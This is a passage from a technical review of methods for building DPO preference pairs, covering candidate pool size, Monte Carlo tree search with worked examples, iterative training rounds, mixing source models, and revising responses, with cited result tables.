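The *LLM-jp-4* recipe described earlier (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) uses four candidates per prompt, filters pairs by score, and discards a pair if one final answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This leaves 154,561 pairs for the 8B model and 144,131 for the 32B model. With filters like these, a larger N could add pairs even under max-min selection, because a bigger pool is more likely to contain two responses with a large enough score difference.

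*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) also describes using four candidates per prompt and a minimum score difference, but its length rule is the opposite. The chosen response must have a longer final answer than the rejected one. Two of the four candidates come from a prompt that asks for very detailed answers, and the judge gave these lower scores on average than the ordinary ones.

N is often larger for narrower tasks. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) is about recommending items to users. Its DPO baseline pairs the best and worst of eight lists for each request and drops requests where all eight tie. With a 4B model, it scored 1.6 points higher than supervised fine-tuning but well below reinforcement learning.

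Some developers use a larger N mainly to judge how easy a prompt is, rather than to find a better response. *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO* (2026) describes training a model to turn questions into database queries and to skip written reasoning when it isn't needed. For each question, the developers draw 16 responses with reasoning and 16 without. If all 16 without reasoning are correct, they count the question as trivial and make one of those the chosen response. More samples make this test stricter. A question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time without reasoning would pass 66% of the time with four samples, but only 19% of the time with 16.

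*Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) describes sampling 64 candidates per problem to capture more varied reasoning and give more informative pairs, and notes that 8 to 16 would also be possible with less compute. The pairs serve as worked examples in the model's prompt instead of training data. The method needs pairs for only a few problems, so generating even 64 candidates for each takes little compute in total.

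## Building pairs by tree search

Rejection sampling generates every candidate from scratch, so it can't reuse the good opening of a response that later goes wrong. Tree search keeps that opening and samples several continuations from it. Kim and colleagues suggested Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to get past the plateau they found near 32 candidates, and their main experiments compare pairs from MCTS with pairs from rejection sampling.

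### When keeping a good opening saves work

Suppose a good response needs five correct steps, and the policy gets each step right with probability 0.3 if the earlier ones were right. A sampled response succeeds with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. Getting one success takes about 412 complete responses on average, and a pool of 32 candidates contains a success only 7.5% of the time.

Now suppose a scorer can tell a good step from a bad one. The developer samples the first step until a good one appears, keeps it, and moves on to the second. Each step takes 3.3 attempts on average, so five steps take about 17. Each attempt is only a fifth of a response, so the total amount of text is about three complete responses. With $k$ equal steps that each succeed with probability $p$, the average cost in complete responses is

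$$\frac{1}{p^k} \ \text{ for independent draws, and } \ \frac{1}{p} \ \text{ for step-by-step search.}$$

This saving depends on scoring partial responses, which only some conditions allow. A program can check a prescribed opening sentence as soon as it is generated, and can detect a violation of a ban on commas at the first comma. But it can't tell from the first half of an invitation whether the last sentence will end with a question mark, and a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem can't grade the second line of the solution.

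A common workaround is to have the policy complete the partial response several times and grade these completions, called rollouts, with the scorer. In the five-step example, a rollout from a good first step succeeds with probability $0.3^4$, or 0.81%, and a rollout from a bad one never does. Four rollouts from the good step all fail 97% of the time, which makes it look just like a bad one. After four good steps, four rollouts include at least one success 76% of the time. Pass-or-fail rollouts are therefore informative near the end of a response and nearly useless at the start. A scorer that gives partial credit helps, because completions of a good opening can score higher on average even if none is perfect.

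With a pass-or-fail scorer, tree search also does little to find the first correct response. Until there is one, every partial response scores zero, so the search has no basis for choosing among them. Completing a partial response that the policy wrote succeeds, on average, exactly as often as sampling a new response from scratch. After the first success, resampling only its last step succeeds 30% of the time. This kind of search should therefore mainly add correct responses to prompts that already have one.

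### How MCTS grows a tree

Kim and colleagues build one tree per prompt. Each node is a partial response, starting with an empty response at the root. Each action adds a chunk of text up to a fixed maximum length, and the tree is at most five actions deep. The algorithm repeats three stages.

The first is selection. Starting at the root, the algorithm moves to the continuation $a_i$ with the highest value of

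$$Q(s,a_i) + c\,\Pi(a_i \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a_i)}$$

This rule is called PUCT, short for "predictor plus upper confidence bounds applied to trees". $Q(s,a_i)$ is the average reward found so far after adding $a_i$ to the partial response $s$. $N(s)$ and $N(s,a_i)$ count the visits to $s$ and to the continuation. $\Pi$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives to the tokens in the chunk, and $c$ is a constant, here 1. The $Q$ term favours continuations that have done well. The other term favours continuations that are likely under the policy but that the search has rarely visited, and it shrinks as visits accumulate.

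Next comes expansion. At the selected node, the policy writes four new chunks and completes each one four times. The reward for a chunk is

$$R = (1-\lambda)\,\bar V + \lambda\,E, \qquad \lambda = 0.2$$

$\bar V$ is the average share of conditions that the four rollouts meet, according to the verifier. $E$ is the policy's own score, between 0 and 1, for how well the partial response follows the instruction so far. The policy is prompted to ignore everything that code can check and consider only matters such as topic and tone, so all the information about the conditions comes from the rollouts.

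Backpropagation then updates every node on the way back to the root. It increases the visit counts and recalculates each value as

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{\sum_i N(s',a_i)\,Q(s',a_i) + R(s')}{\sum_i N(s',a_i) + 1}$$

where $s'$ is the node that action $a$ leads to. The new value is an average of the node's own reward and the values below it, weighted by visits.

Finally, the researchers look for sibling branches (branches from the same node) with rollouts that match the chosen thresholds. They use only the verifier's scores at this stage. The two complete rollouts become the preference pair, and they share a prefix up to the point where the branches split.

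### A small tree by hand

This example reuses the street party invitation, which must have at most 60 words, include "Saturday", contain no commas and end with a question mark. The tree has two actions per node and two rollouts per action to keep the arithmetic short. All the numbers are invented.

| Branch | Text so far | Conditions met by the two rollouts | Self-evaluation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
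| 1 | Join us on Saturday | 4 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| 2 | Dear neighbours, friends and family | 2 and 1 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| 1a | Join us on Saturday from noon until late | 4 and 3 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| 1b | Join us on Saturday, rain or shine | 2 and 1 | 0.8 | 0.46 |

The first expansion creates branches 1 and 2. For branch 1, the rollouts meet 75% of the conditions on average, so the reward is $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.76$. Suppose that each new branch counts as one visit to itself and to every node above it, which gives the root two visits. If the policy's scores $\Pi$ are 0.4 for branch 1 and 0.6 for branch 2, the PUCT values are

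$$0.76 + 0.4\,\frac{\sqrt 2}{2} = 1.04 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.48 + 0.6\,\frac{\sqrt 2}{2} = 0.90$$

Although the policy assigns branch 2 a higher probability, the algorithm selects branch 1 and expands it into 1a and 1b. Branch 1 now has three visits and a value of $(0.86 + 0.46 + 0.76)/3 = 0.69$, and the root has four visits. The PUCT values become $0.69 + 0.4 \times 2/4 = 0.89$ for branch 1 and $0.48 + 0.6 \times 2/2 = 1.08$ for branch 2, so the next iteration explores branch 2.

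To get a pair in which one response meets four conditions and the other meets one, the developer can match the better rollout of 1a with the worse rollout of 1b. Both begin with "Join us on Saturday", and the rejected one continues with a comma. Branches 1 and 2 also contain such a pair, but its responses share no text because the branches split at the root.

### The shared prefix cancels in the DPO loss

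The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Let $u$ be the shared prefix, and let $v_w$ and $v_l$ be the rest of the chosen and rejected responses. Then

$$h(y_w) - h(y_l) = \big[h(u) + h(v_w \mid u)\big] - \big[h(u) + h(v_l \mid u)\big] = h(v_w \mid u) - h(v_l \mid u)$$

where $h$ is again the log-ratio between the policy and the reference. The prefix provides context, but DPO does not directly make it more or less likely. The whole training signal falls on the text after the split.

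Sharing a prefix removes many differences between the two responses that have nothing to do with the score, such as unrelated opening sentences. But a pair that splits late can't teach the policy to write better openings. Pairs this similar may also be more prone to likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less likely.

### Search against sampling with equal datasets

Kim and colleagues compared pairs from their search with pairs from 64 independent candidates per prompt. Both sets had the same number of pairs and the same number of distinct prompts. The table shows the results for training prompts with four conditions.

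| Conditions met, chosen against rejected | IFEval, sampling | IFEval, search | Five-condition test, sampling | Five-condition test, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 1 | 79.24% | 79.48% | 20.54% | 20.39% |
| 4 against 2 | 78.86% | 79.68% | 21.66% | 22.43% |
| 4 against 3 | 76.74% | 79.59% | 19.40% | 21.61% |
| 3 against 0 | 80.06% | 79.39% | 21.54% | 21.56% |
| 3 against 1 | 80.06% | 79.94% | 21.90% | 22.15% |
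| 3 against 2 | 77.52% | 77.89% | 19.52% | 21.51% |

They ran 24 such comparisons, including mixtures of margins and prompts with five and six conditions. Search was ahead on IFEval in 19 of them and on the five-condition test in 21, with average leads of 0.5 and 1.0 points. They concluded that the advantage is consistent but too small to justify the complexity of MCTS in ordinary settings.

For prompts with four or five conditions, search led by an average of 1.5 points on IFEval and 2.2 on the five-condition test when the chosen response met one more condition than the rejected one. When it met three more, the average lead was about zero on both tests. This makes sense if the benefit comes from the shared prefix, because irrelevant differences do the most harm in pairs with a narrow margin. The pattern is less clear for prompts with six conditions, where search led on IFEval at every margin,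 by 0.2 to 1.6 points.

If search helps, it does so through the way it matches the two responses in a pair, because the quality of the chosen responses doesn't explain its lead. Both methods used the same thresholds, so the verifier's scores were the same too. Fine-tuning on only the chosen responses from mixed-margin datasets gave slightly lower IFEval scores with search than with rejection sampling (73.3% against 74.8% for four-condition prompts, and 73.9% against 74.8% for five-condition prompts).

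A developer who can choose the thresholds has less reason to use search. The best IFEval score was 80.06% from sampled datasets and 79.97% from search. Search scored slightly higher on the harder tests, and its best score on the five-condition set was 23.1%, compared with 22.7% for sampling. Sampling also produced more wide-margin pairs, which usually train better, and search produced more narrow-margin ones. Siblings in the search tree begin with the same text and may already have met or broken some of the same conditions, so large differences between them are rarer.

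Results from search also varied less. With four-condition prompts and datasets of equal size, moving from 4-against-1 to 4-against-3 pairs lowered the IFEval score by 5.2 points with sampling and 3.8 with search. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest search for tasks where correctness is hard to measure. This is plausible, since a developer with a poor scorer can't be sure of getting wide margins. But MCTS uses the scorer at every expansion, so a poor scorer could also misdirect the search. The suggestion is untested, because all their experiments used an exact verifier.

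The comparison doesn't control for the compute used in generation. Kim and colleagues describe MCTS as slower and more compute-intensive, but they don't report how many iterations they ran. If a response divides into five equal chunks, following one path to the bottom of the tree takes five expansions. The chunks and rollouts from those expansions add up to roughly 36 complete responses' worth of text, before any self-evaluation. The researchers ran multiple iterations from each root, so the total may well have exceeded the 64 responses used for sampling.

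### Step-level pairs for reasoning

Before this comparison, Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had used MCTS to make preference pairs for mathematics and science questions in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*. Each step-level pair compares two possible next steps after the same partial solution, rather than two complete answers. At each depth of the tree, they label the step with the highest $Q$ as chosen and the one with the lowest $Q$ as rejected. The reward combines the correctness of the final answer with the policy's confidence in the partial solution. They train the policy on the pairs with DPO, then search again with the updated policy.

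A difference in $Q$ is only an estimate of which step is better. Xie and colleagues allow for mistakes by giving each label a probability of being wrong,

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{N(y_w)/N(y_l) + 1}$$

where $N(y_w)$ and $N(y_l)$ are the visits to the chosen and rejected steps. If the search visited the chosen step nine times and the rejected one three times, $\alpha$ is 0.25. The loss then gives a weight of 0.75 to the preference as labelled and 0.25 to the opposite one.

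The baseline trained on pairs of complete responses and also sampled repeatedly from the updated policy. It used the same kinds of scoring, with the number of samples chosen to make the compute comparable. Both versions started from a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on about 540,000 mathematics and coding problems.

| Benchmark | Before preference training | Complete-response pairs | Step-level pairs from search |
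|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| MATH | 28.9% | 32.9% | 32.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 60.6% | 75.3% | 76.4% |
| SciQ (science) | 80.8% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| CommonSenseQA | 54.1% | 63.1% | 74.8% |

Preference training on either kind of pair produced most of the improvement. Search added about one point on three benchmarks and lowered the MATH score by 0.7. The exception was CommonSenseQA, where search added nearly 12 points. Even there, fine-tuning the model to answer without reasoning scored 79.3%, higher than training on either kind of pair.

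The paper's headline scores, 81.8% on GSM8K and 34.7% on MATH, come from a version that also used ground-truth solutions during the search. Using these solutions raised the accuracy of the training signals from 81.2% to 97.9%. The main comparison has no complete-response baseline that also used them, so the extra 2.5 points on MATH are better evidence that accurate labels help than that search does. The experiment also can't separate the effect of finding different responses from the effect of comparing them step by step, because the search version changed both.

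### More correct answers for the same tokens

Standard MCTS uses rollouts to estimate values and then discards them, which is wasteful when each rollout is a complete answer. *FastMCTS* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) keeps every rollout as a new branch of the tree. It also stops descending at a node whose success rate is close to zero or one, and adds new branches there. This gives more varied solutions on easy problems and avoids committing too early to one opening on hard ones.

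Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct generated the solutions and also judged them against the known answers. Independent sampling drew 30 solutions for each English problem and 24 for each Chinese one, which gave it a token budget similar to that of tree search.

| | Independent sampling | FastMCTS |
|---|---|---|
| English problems: tokens generated per problem | 27,800 | 26,200 |
| English problems: correct solutions per problem | 3.46 | 5.88 |
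| Chinese problems: tokens generated per problem | 18,200 | 17,400 |
| Chinese problems: correct solutions per problem | 8.15 | 13.70 |

The tree method produced about 70% more correct solutions than independent sampling, with slightly fewer tokens. Some of the gain comes from reusing text to produce more solutions. The method's settings imply about 33 per English problem, compared with 30. More of the gain comes from a higher share of correct solutions, about 18% compared with 12%.

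Some of that increase may come from varying the worked examples in the prompt, which independent sampling could also do, rather than from the tree. Li and colleagues placed a different random set of examples before each new branch, and they credit this variety with helping the method solve more problems.

A test on 300 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, compared FastMCTS with independent sampling at 25 solutions per problem. FastMCTS averaged 7.95 correct solutions per problem against 7.22 for independent sampling, but the share of problems with at least one correct solution was almost the same, at 61.7% and 61.3%. Without the rule for stopping early, the FastMCTS share fell to 55.9%. These results fit the five-step example. With a pass-or-fail scorer, search finds more ways to finish problems that the policy can already solve, while attempts that share a bad opening fail together.

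The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on up to 16 correct solutions per English problem. Its average score over eight benchmarks was 52.7% with independently sampled solutions and 55.6% with FastMCTS. FastMCTS supplied 288,000 training examples, compared with 197,000 from independent sampling, so more data may explain part of the gain. But FastMCTS still led by 2.4 points when the limit was five solutions per problem and the datasets were closer in size.

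This average depends heavily on a few questions. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40. The FastMCTS model solved three more on each, and those six answers account for 2.2 of the 2.9 points. On a Chinese university entrance exam, the lead of 1.4 points came from a single question out of 69.

Li and colleagues then trained the FastMCTS model with DPO on pairs from the same trees. They treated a step as bad if several rollouts from it had all failed, and paired it with a sibling that had led to a correct answer. If the branches had only one rollout each, they paired the complete branches instead. This raised the average by another point, to 56.6%. They did not run DPO on pairs of independent solutions, which might have added just as much. Their results support search as a more efficient source of correct solutions, but provide little evidence on whether step-level pairs are better.

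### Separating extra responses from step-level comparison

Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest separation in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, although they use reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. They trained models to answer questions by repeatedly calling a search engine. Each node in their trees is one complete step, consisting of the model's reasoning, its search query and the results.

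Their method starts with $M$ independent responses. It picks $N$ steps at random from each response and has the policy continue from there. (In this method, $N$ is the number of branch points, not the number of candidates per prompt.) A random branch point is halfway through on average, so a new branch costs half as much as a complete response. One round therefore gives

$$M(1+N) \ \text{ responses for the cost of } \ M\left(1+\frac N2\right)$$

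With $M = 2$ and $N = 2$, the tree search generates six responses with the compute needed for four independent ones. (The paper's compute formula omits a factor of $M$, but its stated budgets include it.) The search doesn't use value estimates to choose branch points, so any gain comes from the tree structure and not from MCTS's selection rule.

The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's average share of correct answers on four sets of questions that need several searches. The budget includes both tokens and search calls and is measured in complete responses per prompt. Where Ji and colleagues tried several tree shapes, the table shows the result for the best one.

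| Budget | Independent responses | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9% | 31.6% |
| 4 | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| 8 | 31.4% | 36.4% |
| 16 | 33.9% | 37.3% |

The tree method did better with a budget of four than independent responses did with a budget of 16. On simpler questions, which usually need one search, its lead fell from 3.2 points at a budget of two to half a point at 16. Responses to these questions have only about two steps, which leaves little room to branch.

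Ji and colleagues trained with GRPO and varied which responses it compares. Comparing all the responses to a prompt, as GRPO ordinarily does, makes use of the extra responses. Comparing responses within a single tree adds information about steps, because those responses share an opening and differ after the branch.

| Method | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent responses | 31.8% | 31.4% |
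| Tree, comparing all responses | 33.8% | 33.4% |
| Tree, comparing within each tree | Training collapsed | 34.6% |
| Tree, with both comparisons | 36.8% | 36.4% |

At both budgets, the extra responses added 2.0 points and comparing within trees added another 3.0. At a budget of four, much of the gain from comparing within trees comes from Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions on which it added eight correct answers. Without that set, the extra responses added 2.6 points and comparing within trees added 1.8. Both effects seem real, but it is unclear which is larger.

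There is a mathematical link to preference pairs. If every continuation of a step either succeeds or fails, Ji and colleagues show that both step-level DPO and the comparison within a tree change the model's parameters in the direction

$$w\,\big[\nabla \log p(\text{success}) - \nabla \log p(\text{failure})\big]$$

Only the weight $w$ differs. For the comparison within a tree, $w$ is $p(\text{success}) \times p(\text{failure})$, which is largest when the policy succeeds half the time and almost zero when success is very rare. In their version of DPO, $w$ is highest when success is rare. The gains may therefore carry over to step-level pairs, but the policy would learn different amounts from the same hard step under the two methods.

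### When two branches contain the same idea

Search can also spend its budget badly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, argue that visit counts mislead the algorithm when different wordings express the same idea. They use a selection rule called UCT, a close relative of PUCT:

$$Q(v,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N(v)+1)}{N(v_a)}}$$

$N(v)$ counts the visits to the current node, and $N(v_a)$ counts the visits to the branch reached by action $a$. In one of their examples, the first branch solves a problem by substitution and has eight visits. The second makes the same substitution in different words, and the third uses a different method. These two have one visit each. If the parent has ten visits and $c = 2$, the second and third branches each get an exploration bonus of 3.1, while the first gets 1.1. If the two substitution branches shared a count of nine, their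 bonus would be about 1.0, and the search would favour the third branch.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their model, if each inferior strategy appears in $m$ equivalent versions, separate counts eventually lead to $m$ times as much lost reward as shared counts. The model assumes that the number of branches is fixed and the number of visits grows without limit, but their training runs stop after at most 24 iterations per prompt.

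Their remedy replaces the count with an estimate of how familiar a branch is. A small network takes the policy's internal representation of the text as input and learns to predict random values of +1 or −1. If the same representation occurs $n$ times with a new random target each time, the best prediction is the average of the targets, and the expected square of that average is $1/n$. A small output therefore indicates familiar text, and similar branches tend to get similar counts.

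They tested this with reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, using DAPO, a GRPO variant that does not use a tree, as the baseline. Each method trained for 100 steps on eight responses per prompt. The version with learned counts generated up to 12 responses and kept the eight least familiar, so its generation budget differed from DAPO's. At test time, each trained model either sampled answers directly or used standard MCTS with up to 128 iterations.

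| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B, direct | Qwen2.5-7B, MCTS | Qwen3-4B, direct | Qwen3-4B, MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 21.6% | 27.5% | 52.0% | 59.7% |
| Standard MCTS | 22.3% | 27.8% | 53.3% | 62.1% |
| MCTS with learned counts | 24.3% | 29.0% | 54.0% | 63.8% |

Direct sampling is the more relevant test for making training data, because it measures what the policy learned without help from search at test time. In direct sampling, standard MCTS beat DAPO by only 0.7 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3 points with Qwen3-4B. Learned counts increased the lead to 2.6 and 2.0 points. But DAPO with other exploration bonuses and no tree scored up to 23.9% and 53.8%, within half a point of the learned counts. The highest scores, 32.8% and 66.5%, required learned counts at test time as well as in training.

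Near-duplicate branches may be less of a problem for preference pairs. If two branches follow the same idea and both fail, they supply no pair and the second is wasted. But if one succeeds and the other fails, they may differ in little except the mistake, which could make them a better pair than two unrelated solutions. This is a guess, since Zhang and colleagues did not train on pairs. If it is right, finding a correct answer and making preference pairs may need different selection rules.

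## Other ways to improve the pool of candidates

Tree search reuses good openings, but the same policy still generates every branch. If that policy almost never produces a certain approach to a problem, neither 400 independent candidates nor a deep tree is likely to contain it. Developers can instead change how they build the pool by sampling again after training, adding other models or prompts, having a model rewrite its answers, or filtering the candidates before selection.

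### Training and sampling in rounds

In iterative DPO, a developer samples candidates, makes pairs, trains the policy, and samples again from the trained policy. That policy usually also becomes the reference model for the next round. Some papers call this loop online DPO.

Suppose one round raises the policy's average score by one standard deviation and leaves the spread unchanged. The best of five new candidates would average 2.16 standard deviations above the original mean. The original policy would need about 40 candidates to match that. After a second round with the same gain, the best of five would match the best of about 750 from the original policy.

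Real gains are usually smaller. If training also narrows the spread by 30%, the five new candidates match only about 18 old ones. One standard deviation is also a large gain for one round, since a new response would then beat an old one 76% of the time. In the experiment with Tulu by Kim, Bai and colleagues, the second trained model beat the first in 52.1% of comparisons. If scores are normally distributed, that is a gain of about 0.07 standard deviations, so five candidates from the second model match fewer than six from the first. A noisy judge could make the gain look smaller than it was.

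The DPO derivation shows what repeated rounds do in the ideal case. Each round multiplies the probability of a response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so after $T$ rounds

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{T r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With perfect training, $T$ rounds with penalty $\beta$ would give the same policy as a single round with penalty $\beta/T$, so three rounds at $\beta = 0.3$ would match one round at $\beta = 0.1$. In practice, the extra rounds help because they provide new data on the kinds of response that the improved policy writes. But each round's penalty limits only the distance from the previous policy, so the policy can drift further from the original with every round.

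Kim, Bai and colleagues prove that returns diminish in their simplified model, where each response is a number and the best response is a fixed target. After $t$ rounds, the distance between the policy's average and the target is the original distance multiplied by

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta + 2t\sigma_0^2}$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the policy's initial standard deviation. If $\beta = 2\sigma_0^2$, half of the distance remains after one round, a third after two and a quarter after three. The policy's variance shrinks by the same factor, which leaves less variation to select from.

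### What limits the number of rounds

Scoring errors can make later rounds of training harmful. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a 3B Llama model for three rounds. After each round, a reward model scored new candidates to make the next pairs, and the researchers deliberately swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 10% of the pairs. Performance peaked after the second round and fell after the third. They argue that the policy learns some of the wrong preferences, then passes them on when it becomes the reference model for the next round.

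Their remedy is to use a weighted average of the parameters from all earlier rounds as the reference. The resulting model beat the supervised starting model in 68.4% of comparisons. Without a term that keeps the averaging weights spread out, the weights tended to concentrate on one earlier model, and the win rate was 63.0%. Random swaps are probably more harmful than ordinary scoring errors, which mostly affect pairs of similar quality.

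Outputs can also get worse while the target measure improves. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes up to six rounds of DPO for a model that turns another model's internal activations into text. Most of the gain came in the first few rounds, but repetition within outputs kept growing, so the developers used validation results to choose which round's model to keep. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), repeated DPO cycles strengthened certain traits in a 4B Qwen model, in some runs to an extreme, and its sentences became much shorter.

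Another limit is the supply of prompts. *POET* (2025) trains a model to rewrite prompts for image generators, using about 10,000 of 60,000 examples in each round. The model's average win rate rose for six rounds and fell once training began to reuse examples. *BideDPO* (2025), also on image generation, reports a slight decline in the fourth round and suggests that the model's own data had become too narrow.

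The reward model that scores the candidates may also need updating. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of chat models in production, reward models correctly ranked only about 55–60% of the next batch of comparisons from static chats and 50–55% of those from interactive chats, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the problem may be that people's preferences are hard to predict, because even after the developers had added every batch, accuracy on all the data reached only 74.6% for static chats and 65.0% for interactive ones. Still, another round may require new human labels as well as new samples.

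Some developers sample more within each round. *Anyprefer* (2025) describes regenerating a pair until its reward passes a threshold, then training on the accepted pairs and repeating the process with the improved model. None of these experiments compares an extra round with a larger N at the same total cost, including the extra training and any new labels.

### Adding other models, temperatures and prompts

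A developer can also divide the N candidates among several sources, score them together and select a pair as usual. Suppose the policy never solves a certain problem, but another model solves it 5% of the time. Thirty-two candidates from the policy would never include a solution, while 16 from each model would include at least one 56% of the time.

Two earlier results support mixing candidates from different models. In the mathematics experiments with a Python interpreter, candidates from both the current and previous rounds' models worked better than the same number from the current model alone. Tsai and colleagues found that adding a stronger model's answers improved the pool for chat.

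The danger is that the source of a response can give away its label. If the chosen responses mostly come from one model and the rejected ones from another, the policy can learn to imitate the first model's style instead of its quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive how strong this shortcut is. If a feature such as a bulleted list appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's responses and $p_r$ of the rejected model's, a classifier that sees only this feature labels pairs correctly with probability

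$$\frac12 + \frac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If one model uses lists in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, a shortcut based on the presence of a list, rather than on quality, is right 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't make the shortcut less accurate.

Curci and colleagues tested this by replacing the responses in an existing preference dataset. The original responses came from many models, and a language model had judged them. The replacements came from two models of the same family, with the larger model's response always chosen. For a 1B OLMo model, training on the original data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the two-model datasets lowered it by 0.1 on average. With some pairs of models, formatting alone was almost enough to identify the chosen response. On mathematics prompts, a simple classifier ranked chosen responses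 above rejected ones 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another.

They then drew responses from nine models, still without a judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark results and always preferred the response from the higher tier. This raised the average score for three of the four policies by 0.4 to 1.2 points over the average for the two-model datasets, but did not help the fourth. The gains remained well below those from the original data. Part of the improvement may come from the change in ranking method, because the two-model datasets ranked models by size instead of benchmark results.

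Huang and Goyal tested both the source and the labelling rule with UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates after DPO.

| Source of the two responses | Candidates per prompt | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 12.57% | 14.15% |
| The policy itself | 5 | 22.36% | 22.80% |
| Gemma-2-9B only | 5 | 15.89% | 24.57% |
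| Mistral-7B only | 5 | 15.49% | 19.43% |
| Gemma and Mistral, labelled by a reward model | 2 | 14.13% | 20.01% |
| Gemma and Mistral, Gemma always chosen | 2 | 13.26% | 10.31% |

The last two rows use the same responses, so the difference between them comes from the labels. Always choosing Gemma's response lowered the smaller policy's score by almost ten points and left it worse than before training. The comparison between one source and two is less fair because the single-source pairs are the best and worst of five candidates, while the mixed pairs contain one response from each model. Mixed pairs therefore take less compute to generate and have narrower reward margins than the policy's own pairs.

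*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared preference pairs built from the policy's own responses with pairs built from pools of 6 and 11 models, using a reward model to pick the best and worst responses in each case. The three policies in the main comparison had the same average score, to two decimal places, on five general benchmarks. These mostly test knowledge and common sense, and scores hardly changed with any kind of preference data, so the benchmarks may miss differences in chat quality.

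Safety results did differ by the source of the responses. Among models trained on safety prompts, those that learned from their own responses resisted harmful requests best, followed by those that learned from the mixed pools. Pairing GPT-4o's responses with the policy's own was among the worst methods. With these pairs, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, which suggests that the policy had learned to recognise which model wrote each response. A developer who mixes models can check for this by training a small classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones using only style.

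Changing the temperature or the prompt can widen the pool without changing the model. Suppose a higher temperature widens the spread of scores by 20% and lowers the average by 0.3 standard deviations. The best candidate improves only if N is at least 10, while the worst candidate gets worse at every N. Different prompts can have a similar effect, as with the lower-scoring detailed answers in the CantoneseLLM v2 recipe. If one prompt supplies most of the chosen responses, the model can learn to copy that prompt's style instead of learning what makes a response better.

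### Rewriting a promising response

Rewriting means revising a complete response to fix its faults. Suppose a response meets four of five conditions, and a rewrite has a 50% chance of meeting the fifth and a 10% chance of breaking each of the other four. The rewrite would meet all five 33% of the time, compared with about 14% for a new response from the policy in the verifier experiments.

*Preference-Guided Reflective Sampling for Aligning Language Models* (Ye and Ng, 2024) presents an early version of this method. For a budget of N responses, the policy first generates N/2 independently. A reward model selects the best one, and the policy generates suggestions for improving it, followed by N/2 revisions. The final response is the best of all N, so a failed revision doesn't replace a good original.

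The table compares this method with independent sampling at the same number of responses. It gives length-controlled win rates when the system shows the user the highest-scoring response. In this test, the policy revised its responses without first writing suggestions.

| Policy | Best of 16, independent | Best of 32, independent | Best of 16, with revision | Best of 32, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
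| Mistral-7B | 23.90% | 24.85% | 27.19% | 27.17% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.00% | 32.94% | 35.05% | 36.70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.07% | 57.61% | 58.40% | 59.85% |

For all three policies, 16 responses with revision beat 32 independent ones, but without the length correction this held only for Llama. The comparison also counts responses rather than compute. Each revision has to process the earlier response as well as the prompt, and the policy can't start revising until the reward model has scored the first batch. Even so, this is the closest any of these methods comes to a test against a larger N with equal resources.

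Revision depends on the policy's ability to improve its own responses. Even if revisions were no better than new independent responses, the best revision would beat the best original half the time. For one model, Tulu-2-13B, it won less than half the time, so that model's revisions were apparently no better than new responses. Ye and Ng did not test reasoning tasks, where they expect self-improvement to be harder.

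They also fine-tuned a 13B Llama model for three rounds, without DPO, sampling 16 responses per prompt in each round and training on the best responses and successful revisions. With ordinary sampling, the model stopped improving after one round, but sampling with revision kept improving it through all three.

Part of this gain came from the prompt, because the method also added a sentence asking for informative, detailed and in-depth answers. The table shows how often the trained models beat GPT-4 on 200 prompts, with the same sentence added at test time for every method.

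| Sampling method in training | Win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 30.8% |
| Prompts with the added sentence | 39.2% |
| Added sentence and revision | 43.2% |

The added sentence accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. With only 200 prompts, the four-point gain from revision could be due to chance. This older version of AlpacaEval also doesn't correct for length, and the added sentence encourages longer answers.

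For DPO, a developer could use the revision as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* cites work by Dong and colleagues in which a separate model polishes the policy's responses, and the polished versions become the chosen responses. This fits the paper's claim that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. A light revision also leaves most of the text unchanged, so the pair has few irrelevant differences.

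But if every revision is chosen, the policy can learn the reviser's habits, such as longer sentences or a particular opening. Scoring both versions and rejecting the revision if it scores lower would reduce this problem. Ye and Ng apply a similar rule when they train the policy to revise, keeping a revision only if it scores higher than the original.

### Adding or removing candidates in a score range

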